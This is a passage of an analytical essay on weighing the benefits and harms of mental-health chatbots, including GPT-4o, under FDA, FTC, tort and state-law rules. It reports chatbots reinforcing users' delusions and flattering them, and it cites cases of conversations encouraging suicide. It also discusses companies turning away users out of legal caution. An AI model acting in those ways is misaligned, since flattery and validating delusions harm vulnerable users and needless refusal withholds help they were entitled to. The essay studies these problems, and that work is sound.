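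Because OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o for everyone, it could have tested for such an effect by removing the model from a random half of users in February and from the rest in April. It could then have compared how many people in each group showed signs of suicidal planning. If the usual 0.15% did so each week, each group of 250,000 would include 375 such people, enough to detect a change of about a fifth within a week. The comparison would have missed people who left ChatGPT altogether. Half the users would also have spent two more months with a model that OpenAI had found hard to contain, so the company would have needed to monitor them closely.

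### What a single case can establish

A single case can show that a harm is possible and how it happens. Micky Small, a screenwriter in Los Angeles, had used ChatGPT for her work for about a year and a half when it told her that she had lived thousands of past lives. It then assured her that her soulmate would meet her at the beach, and she went and waited for someone who didn't exist. She shared hundreds of pages of logs with CBS News for *These people turned to ChatGPT for information*.

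Small already believed in past lives, which may have made her more receptive. But it is hard to see where else she could have got the idea of this particular meeting, so the logs are strong evidence that ChatGPT caused that delusion. A suicide is harder to attribute because people die by suicide for many reasons. Even a log in which the chatbot encourages suicide can't show whether the person would otherwise have lived.

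Cases can also suggest what to test. Small thinks many delusional spirals began after April 2025, when ChatGPT became able to refer to all of a user's past conversations. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it lacks evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could check by running the same simulated conversations with memory on and off.

Reported cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes suicide. At the world's average suicide rate, about 44,000 of its 500 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect on anyone. The Journal counted seven suicides, fewer than 1 for every 6,000 of those expected deaths. If ChatGPT caused all seven, and journalists learned of only 1 in 100 such deaths, the true number would be about 700. If all seven people would have died anyway, these cases add no deaths to *H*.

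Collections of bad conversations have the same limitation. CBS News describes Stanford research on 19 conversations in which chatbots validated delusions and failed to push back as a person would. Because all 19 went wrong, they can't show how often similar replies leave people unharmed.

Altman wrote that serious problems affect "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Clinicians told The New York Times that this may understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Both statements could be true, because a small share of a large vulnerable group could come to harm. The case reports can't show how small that share is.

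Case reports are most useful alongside tests. In Transluce's simulations, GPT-4o reinforced delusions or mania in most conversations. Together with cases like Small's, this makes it very likely that GPT-4o harmed some users, though nobody knows how many. This evidence is enough to rule out treating *H* as zero and to require a fix, but not to establish whether severe harm was above or below a ceiling. To establish that, OpenAI would have to search its records for similar conversations and find out what happened to a random sample of the users.

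### Why the people harmed have names

When someone dies after talking to a chatbot, investigators can examine the death and often read the chat log, and the family may want answers and find a lawyer to take the case. An averted death leaves much less evidence. Estrella's case is known because he remembers a particular night, but most averted deaths would probably be less dramatic. If a chatbot halves someone's risk of dying this year from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the person will almost certainly live either way and will never know that it helped.

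Some of the people harmed are equally hard to identify. A chatbot that slightly raises the risk of death for millions of users, for example by isolating them, will cause deaths that nobody connects with it. Even Sophie Rottenberg's conversations came to light only months after her death. So counting only named people probably understates both *B* and *H*, and it isn't obvious which it understates more.

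Which people can be identified also changes over time. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, the users who would miss it were easy to identify because they were complaining publicly, but nobody could yet name the people it might harm over the next six months. By the time OpenAI retired the model, plaintiffs had named several people who had died or suffered breakdowns, while anyone who might be harmed by losing it was still unknown. A company that responds to the people it can identify will tend to keep a model while its fans are protesting and withdraw it once families sue.

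Frick's argument gives special protection to people whom a decision-maker can identify beforehand as being at high risk. Learning someone's name only after they die doesn't give them a stronger claim than someone whose death was averted.

### Whether a safer successor settles the matter

If a new model gives users the same help and does less harm, it is a Pareto improvement, and the company can replace the old one without weighing benefit against harm. Let *H*₁ and *B*₁ be the harm and benefit of keeping GPT-4o, and *H*₂ and *B*₂ those of moving its users to the successor, including any distress caused by the change. A net rule favours the successor if

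*H*₁ − *H*₂ > *B*₁ − *B*₂

The left side is the harm avoided and the right side is the help lost.

There is good evidence that GPT-4o's successors give safer replies. Digital Trends reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. When clinicians judged replies for OpenAI in October 2025, the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer bad ones than GPT-4o, according to Platformer. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London also found GPT-5.2 substantially safer. These results cover the models' replies but not how users fared.

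There is much less evidence that GPT-4o's successors help people as much as it did. OpenAI says it made newer models warmer, but GPT-4o's fans say those models feel more distant. Although 99.9% of users had moved on, most of them couldn't choose GPT-4o without paying, so that figure doesn't settle the question. Mint also suggests that GPT-4o's appeal and its danger both came from its tendency to build emotional bonds by mirroring and encouraging people. If so, making a model safer may take away some of what its users valued, though perhaps not what helped them. For example, Estrella might have come through that night with a less flattering model that stayed with him and urged him to call someone.

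A safer successor makes the decision to withdraw GPT-4o much easier, because most users lose little or nothing, but OpenAI may still have to weigh the loss to the few who depend on the old model. OpenAI could have offered those users a longer transition with human support. A harm-only rule or a capped net rule would still require it to withdraw GPT-4o if severe harm was above the limit, however much those users would miss it. The successor must also meet that limit, because a model can be much safer than GPT-4o and still be too dangerous to release.

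## How drug regulators and consumer law weigh benefit against harm

OpenAI alone decided when to restore GPT-4o and when to retire it, and it never had to show anyone that the model did more good than harm. Makers of drugs and medical devices have to show this, and makers of dangerous machinery sometimes have to show it in court. The main lesson for a chatbot company is how regulators and courts assign the burden of proof, because whoever bears it usually loses when nobody can measure *B* or *H* well.

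### Medical devices at the FDA

Under US law, the FDA weighs a device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a risk. Under the FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), reviewers consider how large a benefit is, how many patients are likely to get it and how long it lasts. Symptom relief and better quality of life both count as benefits. A surrogate outcome counts only if researchers have validated it, so the number of helpline referrals probably wouldn't count.

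The maker has to supply the evidence and can't sell the device for that use without it. Reviewers generally disregard purely theoretical benefits and risks. They don't accept isolated case reports as proof that a device is safe or effective, but they may use them to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is questionable. By this standard, Brandon Estrella's account of the night GPT-4o talked him out of suicide couldn't establish a benefit, but Micky Small's chat logs could justify an investigation. The investigation would only collect better evidence, and could find benefits too, so the standard is less unfair to Estrella than it may look.

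The FDA is willing to accept some deaths from a medical device if its benefits are large enough. One of its hypothetical examples is an implant for people with a severe chronic disease who have tried everything else. About 75% of patients benefit substantially, and 1% die from the surgery. The FDA would probably approve the implant, partly because most patients in the example say they would take the risk. Most of the medical and health policy experts whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed would presumably agree. But the patients in the example know the odds, have no alternative and stand to gain a great deal themselves, which is true of few chatbot users.

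All of this applies only to products whose makers intend them to treat or diagnose a disease. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) notes that the FDA's policy on wellness products covers claims about managing stress but not claims to help treat an anxiety disorder. A company can therefore avoid having to prove a medical benefit by not claiming one. Slingshot AI has published a study in which depression scores fell over a year among users of its app, Ash, yet it presents Ash as a wellness product and tells users that the app can't diagnose them.

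Woebot's maker sought FDA authorisation, but closed the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and said the agency hadn't worked out how to handle the large language models the company wanted to adopt. She was explaining the closure of her own product, and there may have been commercial reasons too. General chatbots that no regulator had reviewed remained available after Woebot, which mostly used replies written by its staff, had closed.

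### The November 2025 meeting

On 6 November 2025, a committee of outside experts met to advise the FDA on generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, excluded general chatbots from the discussion at the start. Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI for mental health.

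The committee considered a hypothetical product, a language model that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. Members thought the product could bring treatment to more people sooner, especially in rural areas, but they worried about missed signs of danger, unsafe advice, overuse and changes in the model's behaviour over time.

They also said they would want trials to compare the product with something better than a waiting list and to exclude as few people as possible. They would want researchers to measure how well patients function in daily life as well as their PHQ-9 scores, and to report how often the product misses a safety problem. Neither the Therabot trial nor the Kai trial would fully satisfy them, since both excluded the people most at risk.

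The FDA then asked what would change if people could get the product without a prescription. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that committee members were more comfortable with nonprescription access for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They saw the most risk in a version that would diagnose and treat several conditions in people who had never seen a doctor about them. They worried even more about children and teenagers. *The AI Chatbot Is In* (Lenz, 2025) reports that members were so concerned that they did not know what to say.

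The riskiest product on the committee's list is similar to chatbots people already use. A teenager who feels low can describe her symptoms to a general chatbot, ask what is wrong with her and come back every night for advice, with no clinician involved. The difference is that the chatbot's maker doesn't sell it for that purpose. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, told the committee that the line between wellness products and medical devices is flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

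Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen raised a different worry, that a company might use FDA authorisation to defend itself against lawsuits from people it had harmed. This is a real drawback of regulation, and it would be most serious if the FDA authorised products on weak evidence.

### Allowing use before proof

The FDA has since begun to consider tolerating more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before launch if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards. It raised the question in a discussion paper on which it sought views in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper is not binding. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*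 (2026).

A pilot programme called TEMPO already works this way on a small scale. It lets selected makers offer a device to patients in a Medicare programme before the FDA has authorised it. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency first looks for data showing that the device is adequately safe and works as designed, and for a "reasonable expectation" that it could benefit patients. Makers must then collect data on how patients fare, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. Devices that could pose a serious risk to patients aren't eligible.

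In August 2026, the pilot admitted its first AI therapy product, Limbic's Unpacked, which provides 20-minute sessions by telephone to Medicare patients who have depression or anxiety. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. People with suicidal thoughts or psychotic disorders can't use Unpacked.

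The best public evidence for Unpacked is a study described in Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned 227 volunteers to a single session with a human therapist, a language model on its own, or a language model inside Limbic's system of checks. Clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which of the three had conducted each session. Limbic's system averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, against 3.2 for the language models on their own, and it also scored higher than the human therapists. But the scale only measures how good the therapy looks in a transcript, so the study doesn't show whether patients get better. The FDA may have seen stronger evidence, since Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents.

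TEMPO resembles a capped net rule with a lenient second condition. The FDA first limits the risk of severe harm by choosing low-risk devices for patients under a clinician's care. It then accepts a plausible benefit while the maker gathers proof, as it has long done in the accelerated approval of some drugs. A company that released a general chatbot on the same reasoning would be accepting an uncertain benefit without limiting who uses the chatbot.

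Unpacked still has no authorisation. When Moen checked the FDA's list on 29 September 2026, no other generative AI product for a mental health condition had authorisation either.

### The antidepressant warning

The FDA faced a similar problem with antidepressants, which many young people used and which seemed to endanger a few of them. In 2004 it pooled 24 short trials of nine antidepressants, covering more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with about 2% of those on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide.

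The difference amounts to one extra case for every 50 patients. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* reports a ratio of 1.95 between the two rates, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98, so the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The trials couldn't show how the drugs affected the number of deaths. If about 2,200 of the participants took a drug, then by the rule of three, seeing no deaths is compatible with a suicide rate of up to about 1,400 per million.

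In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most serious kind, for all antidepressants. In 2007 it extended the warning to people up to age 24, as The Hospitalist reports. The drugs stayed on sale, and the agency wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely.

Twenty years later, *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 11 studies, out of 34 identified, that met its standards for research design. These studies found that after the warnings, young people made fewer visits for depression, received fewer diagnoses and took fewer antidepressants. They also had less psychotherapy, so other treatment didn't replace the drugs. Suicides rose, as did a proxy for suicide attempts drawn from medical records. Only one study checked whether doctors were monitoring patients more closely, and it found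 no increase. Soumerai recommended that the FDA move the boxed warnings to the routine warnings or remove them, according to Patient Care Online (2024).

Studies of drug warnings usually extend the trend from before a warning and treat any departure from it as the warning's effect. This is fairly convincing for prescriptions, which doctors could change as soon as they heard about the warning, but less so for suicides, which are rare and have many causes that may have changed in the same years.

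Other researchers think the warning was right. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, argue that placebo-controlled trials support it and that the research blaming it for suicides is flawed. One study, for example, found no added risk among young people taking fluoxetine, but Spielmans and colleagues think its measure of suicidality was probably invalid. The Australian paper criticises a well-known study that linked a 22% drop in prescriptions of common antidepressants to a rise in youth suicide. That study compared national totals, so it couldn't show whether the young people who died had gone without treatment. Both papers predate the 2024 review, but their objections probably apply to some of the research it covers.

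There is good evidence that treatment fell, but much weaker evidence that the warning caused deaths. The warning could have done harm even if the FDA was right about the drugs. Suppose a warning leads 100,000 young people to go without an antidepressant. The pooled trials seem to imply that about 2,000 fewer of them would have suicidal thoughts or behaviour. That holds only if they fare as well as the placebo group, whose members saw researchers regularly and had someone watching for signs of danger. A teenager whose parents cancelled her appointment after reading about the warning had neither. If going without care raised her risk by two percentage points, that would offset the reduction from avoiding the drug.

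A harm signal, even from randomised trials, can show that a product is dangerous without showing that people will be safer after a regulator acts, because that depends on what people do instead of using it. In 2004, the FDA could have planned to measure treatment and monitoring as its antidepressant warning took effect, rather than leaving other researchers to reconstruct them later. Ignoring the signal would still have been a mistake, especially since fluoxetine was then the only antidepressant approved for depression in children, so the benefit of the others was also in doubt.

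A chatbot company that restricts a model after reports of harm knows less than the FDA did. No trial has randomly assigned people in crisis to a chatbot or a placebo, so the company is uncertain about both the size of the harm and what users will do after the restriction.

### Two legal tests that count benefits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The FTC has to prove that a practice is unfair, and if it can't show a substantial injury, the practice continues.

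The FTC's unfairness test comes closer to the pure net rule than anything at the FDA, because the people who benefit need not be the ones who are hurt and there is no ceiling on severe harm. But the FTC weighs a particular practice rather than the whole product. In 1984 it ruled on International Harvester tractors that in rare cases sprayed hot fuel over the driver, causing serious burns and at least one death. The tractors were useful, and very few owners were hurt. The FTC still found that the company had acted unfairly by not warning owners properly, because a warning would have cost little compared with the injuries it could have prevented.

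By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that failed, for example, to warn parents about a known danger couldn't offset that failure with all the good its model does. It could count only what users would lose if it warned parents. The requirement that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury would be easiest to meet for children and people in a psychotic episode. Emotional harm alone isn't usually enough for the FTC, but a risk to health can be. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders were part of an inquiry and didn't accuse the companies of unfairness.

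California's courts put more of the burden of proof on the maker. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man was hurt while operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground, and argued that the machine should have had outriggers and other protection. The state's supreme court held that once an injured person proves that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it.

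Here the product is compared with a safer design. If a family blames ChatGPT's flattery for a death, OpenAI would have to show that a less flattering model would have helped people less, and by enough to justify the added danger; it can't defend the flattery by pointing out that ChatGPT helps people with homework and loneliness. A company that had never compared the two designs would have trouble proving that the flattery was justified.

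The family still has to prove first that the chatbot caused the harm. If the court in the California suits decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the *Barker* test won't apply, and the families will probably have to prove that OpenAI was negligent.

Even under *Barker*, benefits don't always count. Injured people can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way, and the maker can't answer that by proving that the product helps others. Few people would expect a chatbot to encourage a suicide, so lawyers for the families have good reason to make this argument. However, California courts allow it only where everyday experience is enough to judge the design.

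### Laws that set duties or bans

Legislators can also weigh benefit against harm in advance and set rules that apply whatever the benefits in an individual case. California did this with SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026. The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

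An operator can't excuse a missing protocol by proving that its chatbot makes people less lonely. This is reasonable, because the duty to have one burdens users little and doesn't affect the rest of the conversation. The law's reporting rule is weaker because it relies on a surrogate outcome. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they showed, but that number could rise simply because more users were in danger.

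Illinois went further in August 2025, when it barred anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Even licensed therapists may not let an AI communicate therapeutically with clients, though they can use it for tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, keeping records. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. The ban has no exception for products with good trial results, so a bot that passed every test the FDA's committee wanted would still be illegal as a therapist in Illinois. The law's wording also appears to forbid Unpacked, which the FDA allows Medicare patients to use.

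Like the FDA's rules, the Illinois law depends on what a company claims about its product. It exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and people in Illinois can still talk to a general chatbot about their depression. Slingshot AI stopped offering Ash in the state and told people who tried to download it that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The company has an interest in saying so, but it is right that the ban falls most heavily on products built for therapy. Whether the ban makes people in Illinois safer depends on how many of them now see a therapist and how many use a general chatbot instead. The state would have to measure this to know, as with the antidepressant warning.

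Both laws may prove temporary if Congress overrides state regulation of AI, as the White House has urged.

| Rule | Benefit that counts | Who must prove what | If the proof is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Probable health benefit to the intended patients | The maker: benefit outweighs risk | The maker can't sell the device for that use |
| FTC unfairness test | What consumers or competition gain from the practice | The FTC: a substantial injury that consumers can't avoid and benefits don't outweigh | The practice continues |
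| *Barker* risk–benefit test | What the design adds over a safer one | The injured person: the design caused the injury. The maker: its benefits outweigh its risks | Without proof of cause, the maker wins. Without proof of benefit, it loses |
| California's SB 243 | None | The injured person: a violation and a resulting injury | No damages |
| Illinois's ban | None | The state: someone offered AI therapy unlawfully | No fine |

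None of these rules requires a company to prove that a general chatbot does more good than harm before launching it. The *Barker* test can require similar proof, but only after an injured person sues and shows that the design caused the harm.

### Whether liability will silence helpful chatbots

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, the legal scholar Jess Miers and the law student Ray Yeh argue that even this much liability will backfire. Some people, they write, avoid human help because of stigma, cost or fear that someone will call the police, while a chatbot is always available and doesn't judge them. But no company can prevent every suicide among its users, and if it might be liable for any conversation that someone later links to a death, it will protect itself. It may show a crisis line's number whether or not the user has mentioned suicide, or end the conversation.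 Some users will then feel ashamed or rejected and stop confiding in anyone.

Miers and Yeh also expect companies to invest less in detecting suicidal users, because better detection could increase their legal risk. They note that social media companies responded to pressure from regulators by restricting or hiding discussions of suicide, and argue that this pushed people into places with less support. They want legislators to fund better models and consider a legal shield similar to Section 230, the US law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post.

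Their evidence of benefit is weaker than they suggest, because it comes from the surveys of Replika students and of young Americans, neither of which had a control group. But their argument about incentives doesn't depend on those surveys. A family can sue over a conversation that ended in a death, whereas a woman who has a worse night because a chatbot turned her away will never know she has anything to complain about. A company that fears lawsuits therefore has more reason to prevent harmful conversations than to avoid turning away people it could have helped. A rule that counts only harms has the same bias, which is why it favours a useless model.

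Under the *Barker* test, a company is liable for a death linked to a chatbot conversation only if its design caused the injury and it can't show that the design was worth the risk. A model that listens, asks about danger and helps the user reach someone should be much easier to defend than one that flatters the user or helps with a farewell note. Ending the conversation also carries legal risk, because a plaintiff could argue that abandoning someone in a crisis was itself a dangerous design. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA takes a similar view of medical devices in its discussion paper, where sending either too many or too few people to emergency care can be a safety problem.

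Models' behavior so far doesn't fit the prediction well. Families have been suing OpenAI since August 2025, but recent models rarely refused to answer in HealthBench-Psych, and in Transluce's tests they were better than older ones at helping users reach human support. The lawsuits may even have encouraged some of these improvements, though other pressures were growing at the same time. But the cases are still pending, and companies might become much more cautious after losing a large one.

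A shield like Section 230 would also remove the only test that can require a general chatbot's maker to produce evidence of benefit. When Congress protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits in 1986, it kept the requirement for an FDA licence and set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. Miers and Yeh propose no similar safeguards, and they oppose clinical regulation of general chatbots. If their shield became law without such safeguards, people harmed by a chatbot would go uncompensated while others benefited, and the company would have less reason to measure the harm or the benefit.

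## How uncertain benefits can enter a release decision

No regulator checks a general chatbot's benefits before launch, so a company that counts them will usually itself choose the outcome, the comparator and when to measure. Each choice can be defensible and still raise the estimate.

User satisfaction is an easy outcome to raise, and a waiting list is an easy comparator to beat. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, the psychologist Robert Levenson says that trials against a waiting list almost always find that something is better than nothing. The timing of measurement also affects the result. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials that found reductions of 0.26 standard deviations in depression and 0.19 in anxiety, with benefits peaking at about eight weeks. A company that stops measuring at week eight would therefore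 report the benefit near its peak, even if it did not intend to.

Five outcomes, three comparators and four follow-up dates give the company 60 possible estimates. Even if the chatbot had no effect, each estimate would have a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit, so the company could expect one or two such results (60 × 0.025 = 1.5).

Honest estimates can also mislead, because subtracting harms from benefits treats a guess as if it were as reliable as a measurement. Suppose careful case reviews find 4 severe harms per million users a year. In a survey of students who used Replika, 3% said the app had stopped a suicide attempt, which would scale up to 30,000 per million. The net benefit would be 29,996, and it would still be 29,600 if the harms were a hundred times as common. The result depends almost entirely on the benefit estimate, which is the weaker of the two, so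 better evidence about harm would barely change it.

### One model under three rules

A less extreme invented example shows how the three rules handle uncertainty. Compared with no chatbot, a chatbot causes 4 severe harms per million users a year (plausible range 2 to 6) and prevents 8 of comparable severity (plausible range 0 to 20). The ceiling on severe harm is 5.

| Estimates | *H* | *B* | *B* − *H* | Harm-only rule | Net rule | Capped net rule |
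|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central for both | 4 | 8 | +4 | release | release | release |
| Cautious for harm | 6 | 8 | +2 | do not release | release | do not release |
| Cautious for benefit | 4 | 0 | −4 | release | do not release | do not release |
| Cautious for both | 6 | 0 | −6 | do not release | do not release | do not release |

All three rules allow the release under central estimates and forbid it under cautious ones, so the choice of estimates matters more here than the choice of rule.

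The middle rows show a weakness in each of the two simpler rules. The net rule allows the company to release a model that harms 6 people per million, which is over the ceiling, because the company expects the model to avert 8 harms. The harm-only rule allows it to release a model that harms 4 people per million and helps nobody.

### The study most likely to change the decision

Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that the model averts no harms, a 50% chance that it averts 8 and a 20% chance that it averts 20. It also thinks there is a 25% chance that the model causes 2 harms, a 50% chance that it causes 4 and a 25% chance that it causes 6. These probabilities are invented, and they keep the averages at 8 harms averted and 4 caused. The company plans to release the model based on its central estimates, but it can first pay for one perfect study of either harm or benefit. The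 table gives the chance that each study would make the company cancel the release.

| Rule | Study of harm | Study of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-only rule | 25% | 0% |
| Net rule | 0% | 30% |
| Capped net rule | 25% | 30% |

Under the net rule, the harm study could not change the release decision, because even 6 harms are fewer than the 8 the company expects the model to avert. The benefit study would prevent an average of 1.2 severe harms per million users a year, which is the 30% chance that the model averts nothing multiplied by the 4 harms it would then cause.

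A company that applies the capped net rule to cautious estimates starts from the opposite decision, not to release. Neither study alone can reverse it, because the cautious estimate of benefit would still be 0 after a harm study, and that of harm would still be 6 after a benefit study. This company should study harm first, because a rate above 5 would rule out release whatever the benefit.

Real studies can easily miss small changes in rare harms. If the severe harms were suicides, about 88 of every million users would die in a year without the chatbot, which is the world's average rate, and 84 would die with it. A trial would need about 84 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Few companies have that many users, and none could easily keep 84 million people away from its chatbot for a year.

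A trial would need about 840,000 people per group to detect the same proportional change in an outcome a hundred times as common, and a large company could reach that many by staggering a launch. The outcome might be emergency hospital visits or signs of suicidal planning in later conversations. Both would be surrogate outcomes, so the company would need evidence that reducing them would also reduce deaths. The trial would measure only *B* − *H*, so the company would still have to investigate individual cases to estimate *H*.

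### Who pays for uncertainty

Companies have little commercial reason to run either study. Industry experts told Cooper and colleagues that monitoring for overuse, or for people who should be seeing a clinician, often conflicts with a company's financial interests because it may have to turn users away. In *Feasible but Fragile*, Clegg reports psychiatrist John Torous's view that mental health apps competed on clicks and engagement and did not become safer or more effective. He wants enforceable standards so that companies compete on safety and results.

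A rule that considers only harm doesn't fix this, because it gives a company no reason to measure benefit. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the drug policy experts interviewed, including some from drug companies, insurers and patient groups, unanimously rejected the equivalent rule for drugs, which would approve them on safety alone. One reason was that makers would have little incentive to prove that their drugs worked.

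A net rule that uses central estimates gives a company as much credit for a vague estimate as for a precise one. Suppose two companies each estimate that their model averts 8 harms, but one has a range of 0 to 20 and the other has narrowed its range to 7 to 9. Both get credit for 8. If only the lower end of the range counts, the first company gets credit for 0 and the second for 7, so the first has a reason to pay for research. This safeguard is an inference from the example, not a published proposal, though Cooper and colleagues' experts come close to it when they compare a tool's risks with the benefits it guarantees.

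Counting only the lower end of the range gives no weight to real help until someone has measured it well, which is hardest for rare outcomes such as averted deaths. A statistician could also object that the range usually reflects only chance error. A survey of ten million satisfied users would give a very narrow range around a number that is weak evidence about their health, so the lower end should count only if the study had a suitable comparison group.

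A ceiling on severe harm, like those Koessler and colleagues discuss for AI in general, can work the same way if the company has to compare the upper end of its range with the ceiling. The invented company could then pass without changing the model, by showing that harm lies between 3.2 and 4.8. A company with only a trial the size of Kai's would have to use about 9,000 per million, so it couldn't assume the model was harmless just because it lacked evidence of harm.

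A ceiling of 5 harms would also forbid releasing a model that causes 6 and averts 20. People can dispute the number, and a company that sets its own ceiling after seeing the data can always choose one it passes. An outside body should set the ceiling, or the company should at least publish it before the results come in.

Since nobody can count deaths before launch, the company would also need to turn the ceiling into something it can test. Koessler and colleagues distinguish this indirect use of a risk threshold from using the threshold directly in a decision. For example, the company could use the ceiling to set a limit on how often the model may encourage a simulated user's delusion. It would first need to know how often such replies lead to severe harm, which nobody has measured.

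### Safer designs and separate groups

Comparing a model with the safest feasible design can reverse a release decision even on central estimates. Suppose a version of the invented model that flatters users less averts 7 harms and causes 2. Its balance is +5, compared with +4 for the original. The original would avert 1 more harm than this version but cause 2 more, so it now fails the net rule.

This comparison follows the reasoning of the *Barker* case. Levenson has proposed a related comparison for trials, testing AI treatment against a human-based treatment and a minimal one. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, thinks chatbots should ultimately be measured against proven treatments from human providers. These comparisons can show whether a chatbot could do a therapist's job, but not which design a company should ship.

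Building and testing a second design costs money. The company also decides which alternatives are feasible, so it can choose a weak one that its preferred model easily beats. Rivals' scores on an outside test such as Transluce's provide a check on this.

The legal scholar Hank Greely argues in the Academy's volume for judging AI in mental health care separately for each group of patients, because it may be miraculous for some and disastrous for others. For example, if 50,000 of the invented model's million users are minors, and they account for 2 of the 4 harms but only 1 of the 8 averted harms, their rate is 40 harms per million. That is eight times the ceiling, even though the model passes overall. With a million users, the 2 harms could easily be due to chance, but with 100 million, the same rates would mean 200 harmed minors, which would be very hard to attribute to chance.

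To get separate results for minors and people at risk, the company has to identify them, either by collecting sensitive information or by guessing from conversations. Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely, so it is better to choose a few in advance, starting with minors and people who show signs of suicidal intent or psychosis.

### Fixed outcomes and open data

Cooper and colleagues urge designers to state which specific benefits a tool will reliably deliver, and to whom. The company could go further and publish its outcome, comparator and date of measurement before seeing any results. That would reduce the 60 possible estimates to one. Someone would still have to check that the company kept to its plan, because the Kai trial showed that registration alone doesn't ensure this.

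The drawback is that an unexpected benefit can't be counted until a second study tests it. Makers of general chatbots also have an objection, since their products appeal to people by talking to almost anyone about almost anything. Cooper and colleagues concede that sorting users by diagnosis can seem counterproductive for such a product, but they warn that systems designed to serve everyone "risk being accountable to no one". A company needs to specify only the benefits it wants to count against the harm, not every use of its chatbot.

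Greely would ideally require rigorous studies before anyone could market an AI treatment, but he thinks politics makes that highly unlikely. Failing that, he would require those who prescribe or use AI in mental health care to collect extensive data and open it to independent researchers. Torous would start with a large, open study of how people use these tools and how common the risks and benefits are. Outside researchers could then calculate estimates that a company chose not to publish.

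The main drawback is the risk to privacy. Greely warns that removing names from records protects people less and less as databases grow and AI gets better at searching them. Researchers might reduce this risk by running their analyses on the company's servers and taking away only the totals, though this is an inference and not part of his proposal. The company could still avoid recording data that might reflect badly on it, so outsiders would also need a say in what it records.

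### Credit that expires

A company could also count a plausible benefit temporarily, then stop counting it if no study confirms it by a fixed date. In the example, the company might count the 8 averted harms for a year. If no study had confirmed them by then, *B* would fall to 0 and the model would fail the net rule. The FDA has used a similar arrangement for drugs since 1992, but applying it to chatbots is also an inference.

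Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition because of its effect on a surrogate outcome, such as the size of a tumour. The surrogate has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the drug's maker has to run a confirmatory trial. The agency introduced the pathway during the AIDS crisis, when the usual trials were delaying access to new drugs. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

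Confirmatory trials often ran late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Drug makers hadn't finished the trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Trials for four were between 5 and nearly 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with late trials.

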